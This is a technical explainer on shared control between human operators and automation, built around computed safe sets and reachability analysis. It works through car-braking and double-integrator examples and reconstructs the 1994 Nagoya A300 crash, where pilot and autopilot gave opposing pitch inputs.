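# Shared control between human operators and automation using computed safe sets

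## What shared control and safe sets are

In shared control, an operator and an automatic controller influence a machine's motion at the same time. The operator is the person who drives, flies or remotely steers the machine. For example, a lane-keeping system can turn a car's steering wheel with a small electric motor while the driver holds it. If the car drifts to the right, the driver feels a pull to the left and can go along with it, ignore it or push against it, so the car's path depends on both the driver and the system. Pilots experience shared control when a control stick pushes back against their hand, as do people who steer a distant robot while its onboard software helps it past obstacles.

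*A Review of Shared Control for Automated Vehicles* (Marcano, Díaz and colleagues, 2020) traces shared control to 1978, when Sheridan and Verplank described a human and a machine working on the same task at the same time. In traded control, the two work on the same task at different times. For example, an autopilot may steer alone until it reaches the limit of what it can handle, then return the wheel to the driver. Most advanced driver assistance worked this way when the review appeared. According to the review, the main drawback is that drivers come to trust the automation too much and fail to take the wheel back at short notice. Shared control avoids this handover because the driver keeps hold of the wheel throughout.

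Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as shared control. Abbink and co-workers, whose definition the review adopts, set three conditions. The person and machine must act continuously on the same specific task, which excludes a car that controls its speed while the driver steers. Both must perceive and act, which excludes a warning chime. Each must also be able to do the task alone under ideal circumstances, which excludes anti-lock brakes. By this definition, a display that only shows the driver a safe speed supports shared control but is not an example of it, and software that does nothing until the last moment and then takes over completely is close to traded control. Research on safe sets covers both because they use the same calculation.

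The same review compares shared control to a parent teaching a child to ride a bicycle. The parent keeps a hand on the bicycle, leaves the balancing to the child, and takes over more firmly when the bicycle starts to wobble. The parent can judge by eye how much wobble is too much. A controller in a car needs a calculation to make that kind of judgement, because the distance to the nearest obstacle is a poor guide to it.

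### Free of collision, yet unsafe

The state of a machine is the list of numbers that describes it at one moment, such as position, speed and heading. A command is what the operator or the automation sets at that moment, such as a steering angle, braking force or thrust. The constraint set contains every state that is acceptable at the present moment, regardless of what happens next. For a car, it could contain every state in which the car is on the road and touching nothing.

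Derajić (2026), in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation*, works through the example of a robot rolling toward a wall, and the same calculation applies to a car. Suppose the wall blocks the whole road, so the car cannot steer around it, and the brakes can slow the car by at most 6 m/s². The state then consists of the gap d to the wall and the speed v toward it. Full braking from speed v takes v/6 seconds and covers v²/(2·6) metres. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), that is 3.3 seconds and 33.3 metres.

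When the car is 25 m from the wall and moving toward it at 20 m/s, it is touching nothing, so its state lies in the constraint set. But even if it brakes fully from this moment, it hits the wall at 10 m/s, and no other command gives a lower impact speed. Roboticists call this an inevitable collision state. From 40 m away, the same braking stops the car 6.7 m short of the wall.

The safe set separates these two cases. It contains the states from which some available control keeps the machine inside the constraint set from then on. For a car moving toward the wall, these are the states in which the gap is at least v²/12. The required gap grows with the square of the speed, so a car needs 8.3 m at 10 m/s and 75 m at 30 m/s. Later sections reuse this car with the same brakes and wall.

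The word "some" in the definition matters because a driver can be inside the safe set and still be about to crash, for example 34 m from the wall at 20 m/s with a foot on the accelerator. Being in the set means that a way to avoid the crash exists. How that changes with the operator's actions is a separate question. The words "from then on" also matter. A car that starts at the edge of the safe set and brakes fully stays in the set until it stops, so it always has a way to avoid the wall. Mathematicians call a set with this property controlled invariant.

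Smaller sets can also be controlled invariant. A designer who assumes only 3 m/s² of braking would require a gap of at least v²/6, or 66.7 m at 20 m/s, and every state that meets this stricter requirement also has a control input that keeps the system within its constraints. The maximal safe set is the largest controlled-invariant set inside the constraint set. A smaller set gives the operator less freedom but allows gentler manoeuvres or leaves a margin for error.

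The car example also shows why a compromise between two commands does not by itself guarantee safety. A common way to combine them is a weighted average, which Marcano and colleagues write as u = λu_a + (1 − λ)u_d, where u_a is the automation's command, u_d is the driver's command, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. Suppose the car is 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s, the automation brakes at 6 m/s², the driver does not brake, and λ stays at 0.5. The car then slows at 3 m/s² and needs 66.7 m to stop, so it hits the wall, even though it started inside the safe set and the automation's command alone would have stopped it in time.

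### The value function

A controller that should act gradually and a display that should show how close the edge is both need a number, not just a yes or no. The number is built from a margin function g(x), which is zero or positive when the state x lies in the constraint set and negative when it does not. For the car, g is the gap d. The value function V(x) is the smallest margin the car ever reaches, starting from x, when the commands are chosen to make that smallest margin as large as possible. V is zero or positive inside the maximal safe set and negative outside it.

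While the car approaches the wall, V = d − v²/12. When it stands still or rolls away, V = d. At an approach speed of 20 m/s, V is 6.7 m at a gap of 40 m, zero at 33.3 m, and −8.3 m at 25 m. Derajić notes that V can never exceed g, because the minimum is taken over a period that includes the present moment. The difference between g and V is the margin lost to the machine's own dynamics, which here equals the braking distance.

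The method applies to more than obstacle avoidance. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, describe it as choosing a score for whole trajectories, finding the score that results from the best control against the worst disturbance, and using the sign of that score to determine the answer. They list five standard tasks, including staying within constraints and reaching a target by a deadline.

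With one wall and one pedal, pencil and paper suffice. On a curved road with other traffic they do not, and this is where reachability analysis comes in: computing which states can lead to, or can stay clear of, a given set of states. For a machine that moves in discrete time steps, the central equation is short. Oh, Lidard and colleagues (2025), in *Safety with Agency*, who built a safety system for human drivers in a racing simulator, write it as

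V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of V(f(x,u)) }

where f(x,u) is the state one step after command u. The worst margin from now on is either the margin now or the worst margin from the next state on, whichever is smaller, provided that the next command is the best one.

The car example satisfies this equation. Suppose the car is 40 m from the wall at 20 m/s and each step lasts one second. After a second of full braking, it is 23 m from the wall at 14 m/s, and the value is 23 − 14²/12 = 6.7 m, the same as before. After a second at constant speed, it is 20 m from the wall at 20 m/s, and the value drops to −13.3 m. The maximum over commands is therefore 6.7 m, which is smaller than the present margin of 40 m, so the minimum of the two is 6.7 m.

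This check requires knowing V. To find it, a computer starts with V equal to g at every state, applies the right-hand side of the equation everywhere, and repeats. Each pass extends the calculation one step further ahead. V turns negative first at states where a crash within one step is unavoidable, then at those where a crash within two steps is unavoidable, and so on until another pass changes nothing. Stopping earlier yields a set that includes unsafe states. At 20 m/s, one second of full braking covers 17 m, so a calculation that covers only one second accepts a gap of 18 m, even though a crash follows moments later.

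In continuous time the same reasoning leads to a Hamilton–Jacobi equation, named after the nineteenth-century mechanics from which it descends. In the form that holds once the look-ahead no longer matters, it reads

min{ H(x), g(x) − V(x) } = 0

where H(x), the Hamiltonian, is the highest rate of change of V that any available command can produce at state x. Neither term may be negative, and at least one of them must be zero. That H is never negative means that some command always stops the value from falling. That g − V is never negative repeats the point that the future margin cannot exceed the present one. And one of the two must vanish because either the worst moment is now, or the best command can do no more than hold the value where it is.

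For the approaching car, the Hamiltonian is the term that equals zero. The gap shrinks by v metres per second, while braking at b m/s² shortens the braking distance by v·b/6 metres per second. At full braking, b = 6, so the two rates cancel and V stays constant. At 20 m/s without braking, V falls by 20 m every second.

### Disturbances as an opponent

Brakes do not always deliver what the data sheet promises, other road users move, and wind pushes aircraft about. Reachability analysis handles this by adding a second input, the disturbance, about which the designer assumes only that it stays within a known bound. The calculation then treats the disturbance as an opponent in a game. The controller picks commands to keep the margin up, and the disturbance takes whatever permitted values bring it down. In Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability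 for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, the discrete equation accordingly gains one more operation:

V(x) = min{ g(x), max over u of min over d of V(f(x,u,d)) }

with d now standing for the disturbance. The order of the two inner operations gives the disturbance an advantage, since its minimum comes after the choice of command. Bansal, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, a standard tutorial, explain why this is reasonable even though the wind does not watch the pilot's hands. Among all the disturbances that could occur, one will happen to be the worst for the command just given, and a guarantee has to hold for that one too. What the disturbance may not do is anticipate commands that still lie in the future.

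Suppose that a wet surface can reduce the car's braking by up to 1 m/s². In the worst case, the car brakes at 5 m/s², and the gap it needs at 20 m/s grows from 33.3 m to 40 m. A car with a 36 m gap was safe under the first calculation but is not under the second, although it would stop in time on a dry road. The method is conservative because it protects against everything within the bound, including combinations that may never occur. It gives no guarantee for conditions beyond the bound.

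Bansal and colleagues use the example of two aircraft that must not come within five miles of each other, with the second aircraft treated as the disturbance. They compute the set of states from which the second aircraft can force the two that close, whatever control the first applies, and call it the backward reachable set. Much of the literature works with this unsafe set. The safe set is everything outside it, and the same value function describes both.

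### Control barrier functions

The value function identifies the boundary but does not limit how fast the machine may approach it. A control barrier function adds that limit. It is a function of the state that is zero or positive on a safe set, and at every state some available command must keep it from decreasing faster than a permitted rate. That rate shrinks with the function's value and reaches zero at the boundary, so a machine that respects the limit can get close to the boundary but cannot cross it.

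As Derajić notes, a simple choice is to make the permitted decrease proportional to the value. For example, the car's V could be allowed to fall by at most its own value per second. At 20 m/s and a gap of 100 m, V is 66.7 m, so the car does not have to brake, although V then falls by 20 m per second. At the same speed and a gap of 40 m, V is 6.7 m and the car must brake at 4 m/s² or more. At 33.3 m it must brake at the full 6 m/s². A car holding 20 m/s must start braking when the gap reaches 53.3 m, well before the last possible moment.

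Distance alone would fail as a control barrier function here. Braking changes the speed first and the gap only later, so the gap shrinks at 20 m per second whatever the brake pedal does at that instant. At the wall, no command could immediately bring that rate to zero. The car can meet the condition because V includes the braking distance.

Oh and colleagues state that a sufficiently smooth value function is a control barrier function for the maximal safe set. Derajić more cautiously calls it a candidate, because value functions often have kinks. For instance, when an obstacle is straight ahead, swerving left and swerving right may be equally good, and V has no single slope there from which to compute a rate. Engineers can also design a barrier function by hand, which avoids the large calculation but usually captures only part of the maximal safe set.

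### What the calculation costs

The standard way to compute V is to lay a grid over all possible states and store one number at each grid point. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, a 2026 text, gives the arithmetic.<br>

*Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) calculates that a grid with 101 points per coordinate has 10,201 points for two coordinates, more than 10⁸ for four and more than 10¹² for six. Storing one number at each point of the six-dimensional grid would take several terabytes. The example of the car and the wall has two coordinates. A car that also steers needs four, two for position, one for heading and one for speed. Modeling skidding adds sideways slip and rate of turn, which brings the total to six for a single vehicle.

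Six dimensions is also about the limit for the software. In *OptimizedDP*, Bui, Giovanis and colleagues (2022) present a solver that handles up to six dimensions, which they consider the practical limit on a personal computer with 32 GB of memory. Derajić writes that grid methods can usually handle up to roughly five or six state variables, with computation times of seconds to minutes.

For shared control, the time needed to compute a set matters as much as the memory. A set is valid only for the obstacles and dynamics used to compute it, and a driver keeps meeting new ones. Engineers have traditionally computed the set in advance and looked up values during operation. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, show that this is no longer necessary for small problems. On one workstation graphics card, their solver recomputes a three-dimensional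 set 112 times per second and a four-dimensional one 61 times per second. The four-dimensional grid is coarse, with 31 points per coordinate, which would be more than 3 m apart if spread over 100 m of road. With 51 points per coordinate, one solution takes 0.22 seconds, too slow for a controller that updates 30 times per second, and Weekly and Bayen state that the exponential growth with the number of coordinates remains.

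Beyond that, researchers either split the machine's dynamics, where possible, into smaller parts that they can solve separately, or replace the grid with a neural network. The network estimates V at a given state, and researchers train it until its estimates roughly satisfy the equation at many sampled states. Feng and colleagues tested their version on problems with up to 80 dimensions. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a 13-dimensional quadrotor and a 40-dimensional benchmark.

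A network satisfies the equation only approximately, so the automatic guarantee is lost. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) explains that an estimate below the true value takes some freedom from the operator, while one above it can let an unsafe state pass as safe. The usual training method penalises both errors equally. The paper's method pushes the estimate toward the cautious side, but a check on finitely many samples can certify the result only with some probability. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) also offers a probabilistic certificate for learned sets.

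The design of the network can provide some protection. Derajić has the network learn only the difference between g and V, and forces that difference to be zero or positive. For the car, the network would learn the braking distance and subtract it from the measured gap. Even a badly trained network could never classify a state inside the wall as safe, though it could still underestimate the braking distance.

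### Three uses in shared control

A computed safe set can inform the operator. At a gap of 40 m, the car's highest safe speed is √(12·40), or about 21.9 m/s. A mark on the speedometer can show this speed, and a pedal that stiffens can convey it by touch.

A designer can also use the set to predict conflict, when operator and automation command opposing actions or pursue different goals. If the automation starts to brake at 53 m and a driver usually waits until 40 m, the two will work against each other between those distances, and the designer can calculate this before anyone drives the car.

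The third use is to intervene through a safety filter, which is software that checks each command against the safe set and changes it when necessary. This use needs the most accurate calculation. If a mark on the speedometer is slightly off, the driver can still see the wall and brake earlier, but a filter with the same error either brakes a car that was in no danger or lets through a command that leads to a crash.

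## How the safe set depends on what the operator does

The car in the previous section could brake at 6 m/s², and the calculation did not depend on who applied the brakes. Suppose instead that the automation can supply only half of that braking and the driver must supply the rest. From 40 m away at 20 m/s, the car stops in time only if the driver helps, so anyone who computes a safe set for shared control has to assume something about what the operator will do.

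In their 2009 conference paper *Reachability analysis for continuous systems under shared control*, Matni and Oishi argue that an operator's actions are extremely difficult to model explicitly, and that such a model often does not carry over to other systems. They instead compute the safe set several times, each time assuming that the operator is an opponent who pushes the machine toward danger, is absent, with hands off the controls, or is a helper who does exactly what safety requires. Real operators fall between the opponent and the helper.

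### Opponent, absent or helper

Matni and Oishi consider machines whose state x changes at a rate f(x, u_c, u_h), where u_c is the automation's input and u_h is the operator's. Both inputs have fixed limits, and the operator's range, U_h, includes zero. They define three kinds of set, each based on a different assumption about u_h.

An invariant set contains the states from which, for every operator input in U_h, the automation has an input that keeps the machine inside the constraint set from then on. In logical shorthand this is ∀u_h ∃u_c, or "for all u_h there exists a u_c". A user-invariant set requires this only for operator inputs within some smaller range. A user-assisted-invariant set, written ∃(u_h, u_c), requires only that some pair of inputs keeps the machine inside the constraint set, and the operator has to supply u_h.

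These quantifiers determine the Hamiltonian, which in the previous section was the highest rate of change of the value function V that any available command could produce. With two inputs, V changes at the rate ∇V·f(x, u_c, u_h), where ∇V lists the slopes of V along each coordinate of the state. Bansal and colleagues give a rule for translating quantifiers into operations. For a safe set on which V is positive, "there exists" becomes a maximum and "for all" becomes a minimum. The three assumptions about the operator then give three Hamiltonians:

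Opponent: H = max over u_c of min over u_h in αU_h of ∇V·f(x, u_c, u_h)

Absent: H = max over u_c of ∇V·f(x, u_c, 0)

Helper: H = max over u_c of max over u_h in αU_h of ∇V·f(x, u_c, u_h)

The designer chooses the factor α, between 0 and 1, which scales the operator's range.

Each calculation defines a level of safety. A state is safe if it belongs to the opponent set, where the automation can protect the machine whatever the operator does within αU_h. It is marginally safe if it lies outside that set but inside the set for an absent operator, where the automation can protect the machine as long as the operator does nothing. It is recoverably safe if it belongs only to the helper set, where the automation will fail on its own and the operator has to act.

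The safe set in the previous section assumes that the machine can use every available control, including the operator's. It therefore matches the helper set with α = 1, the largest of the three. Matni and Oishi use "safe" for a smaller set. They also prove that the opponent set and the absent set are both user-invariant. Inside either set the operator may help but does not have to, whereas outside both the system eventually fails if the operator does nothing.

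The sets are nested because zero is always among the operator's options. If the automation can keep the system safe for every operator input from −2 to 2, it can do so when the input is zero, so every state in the opponent set is also in the absent set. If it can keep the system safe when the input is zero, a helper can simply do nothing, so the absent set lies inside the helper set. The Hamiltonians have the same ordering, since a minimum over a range that contains zero cannot exceed the value at zero, and a maximum cannot fall below it. A larger α shrinks the opponent set and enlarges the helper set. A designer can vary α to compute as many intermediate levels as the application needs.

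### A worked example

Matni and Oishi illustrate the levels with a double integrator, an object on a straight line whose acceleration is the sum of the two inputs. Its state is its position x1 and velocity x2, which must both stay between −5 and 5. Each input ranges from −3 to 3. The example has no units, but metres and seconds make it easier to picture. The automation always brakes at its full 3 m/s².

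An opposing operator whom the designer limits to 2 m/s² (α = 2/3) leaves a net braking of 1 m/s². With hands off it is 3 m/s², and with full help 6 m/s². If a stands for the net braking and p1 and p2 for the slopes of V in position and speed, all three Hamiltonians take the form

H = p1·x2 + a·|p2|

The automation contributes 3|p2| by choosing the sign of its input to suit the slope. The opponent subtracts 2|p2| from this, and the helper adds 3|p2|.

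The boundary of each set follows from the braking distance. At a positive speed x2, the object travels another x2²/(2a) before it stops, and it has to stop by position 5. The boundary is therefore

x1 + x2²/(2a) = 5

The value function near this boundary is V = 5 − x1 − x2²/(2a), with slopes p1 = −1 and p2 = −x2/a. Substituting these slopes into the Hamiltonian gives −x2 + x2 = 0, so the best braking keeps V constant, as it did for the car. For negative speeds, the boundary is the mirror image, at position −5.

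At position 4 the object has 1 m left, so the formula gives a highest permitted speed of √(2a). The last column of the table shows how much of the constraint set, a 10 by 10 square, each set covers.

| Assumed operator | Net braking a | Stopping distance from 3 m/s | Highest speed at position 4 | Share of constraint set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes with up to 2 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 4.5 m | 1.41 m/s | 60% |
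| Hands off | 3 m/s² | 1.5 m | 2.45 m/s | 86% |
| Helps with up to 3 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 0.75 m | 3.46 m/s | 93% |

Matni and Oishi start the object at position 4 m with a speed of 3 m/s. It can stop within the remaining metre only if the operator helps, so this state is recoverably safe. In their simulations, the object leaves the constraint set when the operator opposes the automation or does nothing, but stops at 4.75 m when the operator helps.

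The operator does not have to brake fully to achieve this. A combined deceleration of 4.5 m/s² stops the object in exactly 1 m, so 1.5 m/s² from the operator is enough if it comes at once. Braking late is a far bigger problem than braking gently. If the automation brakes from the start and the operator joins in later at full strength, the object stays inside the limit only if the operator begins within 0.18 seconds. Few people could notice the danger and press a pedal in that time. *Reachability-based abstraction for an aircraft landing under shared control*, the 2008 paper by Matni and Oishi that introduced the three levels, acknowledges that its helper acts "as precisely as any automaton". Near its outer edge, the recoverably safe level includes states from which a real operator would fail to recover.

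### How strong an opponent to assume

The most cautious choice is to let the opponent use the operator's full range. In the double integrator that range is as large as the automation's, so the net braking falls to zero. The opponent can then prevent a moving object from slowing down until it leaves the constraint set. Only an object at rest could stay inside, and only if the automation cancelled every push without delay. With a delay of 0.1 s, the object would gain 0.3 m/s that the automation could not remove while the operator kept pushing. If the operator were any stronger than the automation, the safe set would be empty.

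The safe set shrinks quickly as the two approach equal strength. It covers 79% of the constraint set with an opponent of 1 m/s², 60% with 2 m/s², 42% with 2.5 m/s² and 19% with 2.9 m/s². Matni and Oishi write that an unrestricted opponent often leaves no safe states. In the 2008 paper, they note that if they had assumed such an opponent in their earlier analysis of aborted landings, the resulting advice would have been never to land.

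A safe set can be empty however powerful the automation is. In *Multi-Adversarial Safety Analysis for Autonomous Vehicles*, Bahati, Gibson and Bayen (2021) computed an empty set for an automated car driving between two cars whose human drivers they treated as opponents. The human drivers could accelerate or brake at up to 1.5, and the automated car at up to 2. If the car in front brakes while the car behind accelerates, the space between them closes whatever the car in the middle does, so even much stronger brakes and a more powerful engine would not have helped.

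Bahati and colleagues recovered a non-empty set by assuming more about the driver behind. They used a standard traffic model in which a driver slows down as the gap ahead shrinks, and let the opponent choose only that driver's reaction time. They warn that any such model will sometimes fail to match what people do. Their human drivers are in other cars, but a designer must also choose how much to assume about an operator who shares control of the same machine. Assuming less about the person gives a guarantee that covers more behaviour but fewer states.

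Matni and Oishi still treat the operator as an opponent but limit the inputs it can use. For the aircraft, they allowed the pilot a quarter of the full input range, which they call a reasonable estimate for normal operation, though they present no supporting measurements. Recordings of operators can provide a better basis for the limit. Even then, a limit that fits ordinary operation may fail in an emergency, when a startled operator is more likely to use the full range.

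The double integrator shows what happens when the operator exceeds the input limit. Suppose the object is at position 4 and moving at 1.41 m/s, on the edge of the safe level. If the operator pushes forward with 2 m/s², the automation still stops the object at position 5. If the operator pushes with 3 m/s², the two inputs cancel and the speed stays at 1.41 m/s. For the first 0.47 seconds, the operator can still prevent failure by letting go. After that, the operator has to brake. After 0.59 seconds even full braking is too late, and if the operator keeps pushing, the object passes position 5 at 0.71 seconds.

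Matni and Oishi describe the outer levels as a buffer in which the operator can recover from such a mistake. In this example, the recoverably safe part of the buffer lasts only 0.12 seconds. A designer who relies on the operator to correct an error therefore needs to check both how large the levels are and how long the machine takes to cross each one.

### What the automation can react to

The order ∀u_h ∃u_c matters because it lets the automation's input depend on the operator's. Suppose instead that the automation had to fix all its future inputs in advance. The operator might accelerate the object steadily at 2 m/s² in either direction. With the same inputs from the automation, the two resulting positions would be 2t² metres apart after t seconds. After 2.24 seconds they would be 10 m apart, and from then on at least one would lie outside the constraint set. No state would be safe for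 longer than that, whereas automation that can react keeps 60% of the constraint set safe indefinitely.

*On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions* (Leung, Schmerling and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about traffic. An automated car can plan a path that avoids every place another driver could reach, but the further ahead it plans, the larger this region grows, until there may be no path left. The automated car has much more room if the calculation accounts for its ability to swerve when the other car does.

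But the Hamiltonian for an opposing operator seems to contradict the definition. Like the earlier calculation with a disturbance, it lets the opponent respond to the automation's current input, while ∀u_h ∃u_c lets the automation respond to the operator's. Mitchell (2020), in *A Robust Controlled Backward Reach Tube with (Almost) Analytic Solution*, explains when this difference disappears. If the motion splits into separate terms, each containing at most one of the two inputs, neither side's best input at a given moment depends on the other's input at that moment. The double integrator meets this condition because its inputs simply add. Full braking is the automation's best input whether the operator is pushing forward or backward, so the automation only has to respond to the resulting position and speed.

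The order in which the operator and the automation choose their inputs can matter when those inputs are multiplied together. For example, if an operator steers a car while the automation chooses between driving forward and reversing, the direction in which the car turns depends on both choices. If the automation knows which way the wheels point, it can always make the car turn left, but if it has to choose first, the operator can always make the car turn right. The designer of such a machine has to decide whether the automation can measure the operator's input quickly enough to use it.

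The helper set avoids this difficulty. Mitchell points out in *Comparing Forward and Backward Reachability as Tools for Safety Analysis* (2007) that the order of the quantifiers does not matter when they are all "there exists", because both inputs then serve the same purpose.

### Levels that inform the operator

Matni and Oishi compute the levels to inform the operator about the consequences of an input, and they do not enforce the boundaries. In the safe level of the double integrator, the operator can apply an acceleration of up to 2 m/s² without leaving that level. Exceeding this limit may move the state into the marginally safe level. The limit is a recommendation until the state becomes recoverably safe, where braking is required.

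The guarantee for each level holds only if the automation uses its best input when the state reaches a boundary, because every Hamiltonian contains a maximum over u_c. The automation in the example meets this condition because it always brakes. Automation that tried to hold a constant speed of 3 m/s would have to switch to braking in time. Otherwise, it could drive the object out of the constraint set from a state in the safe level, even if the operator did not touch the controls.

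The calculation is different when the automation can override the operator. Chaubey, Verdoja and colleagues (2025) designed a controller that changes the user's command only as much as needed to keep the machine safe, whatever the user does. Oh and colleagues likewise compute their set for a single command, which the driver normally supplies but the filter can replace, so they don't treat the driver as a separate player. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) instead model the pilot and base their guarantee on being able to switch the automation off.

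In the double integrator, if the automation could disconnect the operator instantly and still brake at 3 m/s², the result would be the same as if the operator had let go. Every marginally safe state would then be safe against any operator. The guaranteed share of the constraint set would rise from practically zero, against an opponent with the full range of 3 m/s², to 86%, but the operator would no longer be able to cross the boundary on purpose.

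## Finding conflicts between operator and automation before operation

Unlike the double integrator, which obeys one fixed set of rules, an airliner's automation has many modes, such as manual flight, altitude hold and an automatic climb away from the runway. Each mode divides the controls differently between pilot and autopilot, so each has its own safe set. A pilot who presses a button to change mode can therefore leave the safe set before the aircraft has moved. Once the sets are computed, a designer can search for such cases without flying the aircraft. Matni and Oishi devised their levels of safety in 2008 with one accident in mind.

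### The Nagoya accident

On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission reconstructed the flight from the cockpit voice and flight data recorders in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). The plane crashed 100 seconds after the first error.

Two surfaces on the tail raise and lower an A300's nose. The elevator is a hinged flap that the pilot moves with the control column. The stabiliser is the larger surface that carries the elevator. It normally turns slowly until the pilot no longer has to push or pull on the column, which pilots call trimming. The stabiliser has about three times the elevator's area, so moving it one degree has a much larger effect than moving the elevator one degree.

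The first officer was flying the approach by hand. At about 1,070 feet he accidentally triggered the go-around lever, which sits just below the knob of the thrust lever. In a go-around, the crew abandons the landing and climbs away. Thrust increased, and the aircraft levelled off above its descent path. The captain noticed, apparently told him to disengage the mode, and warned him twice more that it was still active. The crew failed to disengage it, probably because they pressed only the button for landing mode, which does not cancel a go-around. Thirteen seconds after the first officer triggered the lever, one of the pilots switched on both autopilots, which also went into go-around mode, though it is unclear from the recordings which pilot did this.

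The autopilots now commanded a climb while the first officer pushed the column forward to descend. His push overrode them at the elevator but not at the stabiliser. Within 18 seconds the stabiliser moved from 5.3° to 12.3° nose-up, close to its limit, while the elevator moved further nose-down. For a time their effects largely cancelled, so the flight path showed little of the growing opposition between the two surfaces.

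At about 700 feet the first officer switched the autopilots off, but the stabiliser stayed where it was. The aircraft slowed, its nose rose, and an automatic protection against stalling increased the thrust. Because the engines hang below the wings, the added thrust pushed the nose up further. The captain took over, found he could not lower the nose, and decided to go around after all. At full thrust the aircraft climbed to 1,730 feet and pitched up to 53°. It then stalled, because its wings met the air at too steep an angle to produce enough lift, and fell to the ground.

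The Commission found no malfunction that contributed to the accident. In go-around mode, the design allowed the pilot and autopilot to give opposing pitch inputs at the same time without warning the crew. Airbus had planned a sound to play whenever the stabiliser moved. After the British regulator asked for less frequent alerts during automatic landings, Airbus removed the sound from all flight under autopilot command.

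In most modes other than go-around, pushing on the control column with more than 15 kg of force disconnected the autopilot. In June 1993, Airbus recommended but did not require a modification that extended this to go-around mode above 400 feet. China Airlines postponed the modification until the flight computers needed repair. The Commission concluded that it would have prevented the conflict from building up.

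Crews had already fought the autopilot in this way in 1985, 1989 and 1991. In the 1991 incident, near Moscow, an Airbus A310 pitched up to 88°, slowed to 30 knots and stalled repeatedly before the crew regained control. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, writes in *Airbus 300B4-622R* that the designers assumed crews would not make long or continuous control inputs while the automatic flight system was on. In Matni and Oishi's terms, the designers had not allowed for an operator who keeps acting as an opponent.

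### A safe set for each mode

Matni and Oishi describe the aircraft's motion with four numbers. Two are the angle of attack, at which the wing meets the air, and the rate at which the nose rises or falls. The other two describe the angle of the flight path, which is positive in a climb. One is the trim angle, which is the flight path angle without an elevator command, and the other is the departure from that angle. The trim angle is different from the stabiliser's angle, so its values do not match the 12.3° in the accident record.

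The constraint set limits the angle of attack to ±11.5° and the flight-path angles to 13.3°, and excludes states in which the elevator would reach its stops. The model has seven modes.

| Mode | Flight-path command through the elevator | Trim angle |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Pilot chooses between −13.3° and 13.3° | Zero |
| Go-around | Automation commands 6.65° | Zero |
| Altitude hold | Automation commands 0° | Zero |
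| Go-around with pilot override | Pilot commands −13.3° | Automation drives it toward a climb, with a reference of 10° |
| Manual, out of trim | Pilot chooses between −13.3° and 13.3° | Stays where the override left it |
| Trim-back (two modes) | Automation | Automation returns it to zero |

Each fully automated mode needs only one safe set. For the two manual modes, Matni and Oishi compute all three levels, from safe to recoverably safe. In the override mode, they assume that the pilot commands the steepest descent throughout while the automation trims for a climb. This fixes both inputs, so there is again only one set to compute. The trim angle changes by 0.5° per second in this mode, so it takes 20 seconds to reach 10°.

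Nobody can predict whether or when a pilot will change mode, so Matni and Oishi leave mode changes out of these calculations. They compute the safe set for each mode separately and then overlay the sets. A change of mode leaves the aircraft's position and motion as they were, so it is harmless if the current state lies in the safe sets of both modes. If the state lies only in the safe set of the current mode, the pilot loses the guarantee of safety by changing mode.

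In their version of the accident, the model settles at a state with a trim angle of 10° while the pilot and automation oppose each other. This state is inside the safe set of the override mode because the two opposing commands together keep the aircraft within its limits. Once the pilot switches to manual, the same state is only marginally safe. The fully safe set is empty at this trim angle, so no angle of attack, pitch rate or flight path would make the aircraft safe against even a modest wrong input.

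The aircraft remains marginally safe if the crew leave the elevator alone or keep commanding a descent. It becomes unsafe if they change their plan and command a climb, which Matni and Oishi assume is 6.65°, the same angle the automation commands in a normal go-around. The pilot's range of commands does not shrink to allow for the trim, so the trim and the commanded climb add up to 16.65°, more than the 13.3° limit on the flight-path angles. The state passes through the recoverably safe set and then leaves it, which Matni and Oishi interpret as the stall.

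### How closely the reconstruction fits

The calculation shows how a change of mode can remove a safety margin, but it is a rough model of the Nagoya flight. The aerodynamic data come from the Douglas DC-8, an older airliner, and the pilot's inputs are assumptions. The equations hold for speeds near 144 knots, but the real aircraft slowed to less than 75. They also leave out thrust, which did much to raise the nose.

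Matni and Oishi's account also differs from the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's on what the crew did and knew. Matni and Oishi write that the pilots pulled the nose up during the second go-around. The Commission concluded that the captain was still trying to push it down and pulled only once the aircraft was diving. Matni and Oishi also write that the crew did not know they had started a go-around but did know that the aircraft was out of trim. According to the Commission, the captain had seen the go-around mode and seems not to have known where the stabiliser was. The model therefore supports the claim that switching to manual was hazardous, but not a particular explanation of the stall.

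Matni and Oishi also knew what to look for. Their model includes an override mode in which the pilot pushes until the trim reaches 10°. A designer who shared the original assumption about crews would have left this mode out, and the calculation would have shown no problem. Designers who compute the sets must still search for things that operators might do. In this case, they could have learned of the missing mode before 1994 from the three earlier incidents.

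### From continuous sets to a small discrete model

A pilot cannot read a four-dimensional set during an approach, so the designer must first reduce the sets to a few named conditions that a cockpit display can show. In their 2009 paper, Matni and Oishi give a general method for doing this for a single mode. The designer chooses how many nested sets to compute, and each ring between two neighbouring sets becomes one discrete condition. Three sets produce four conditions: safe, marginally safe, recoverably safe and unsafe.

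Since the sets are nested and the state changes continuously, the machine can move only between neighbouring conditions. It must pass through the two intermediate conditions to go from safe to unsafe, so each step toward unsafe can serve as a warning. The machine may not always be able to return to the previous condition.

For each condition, the operator needs to know three things:

- which inputs are free, because they cannot lower the level of safety
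- which inputs may lower the level without causing failure
- which inputs are required to prevent failure

For the double integrator, the required input is braking, but the formula printed in the 2009 paper has the wrong sign and would speed the object up.

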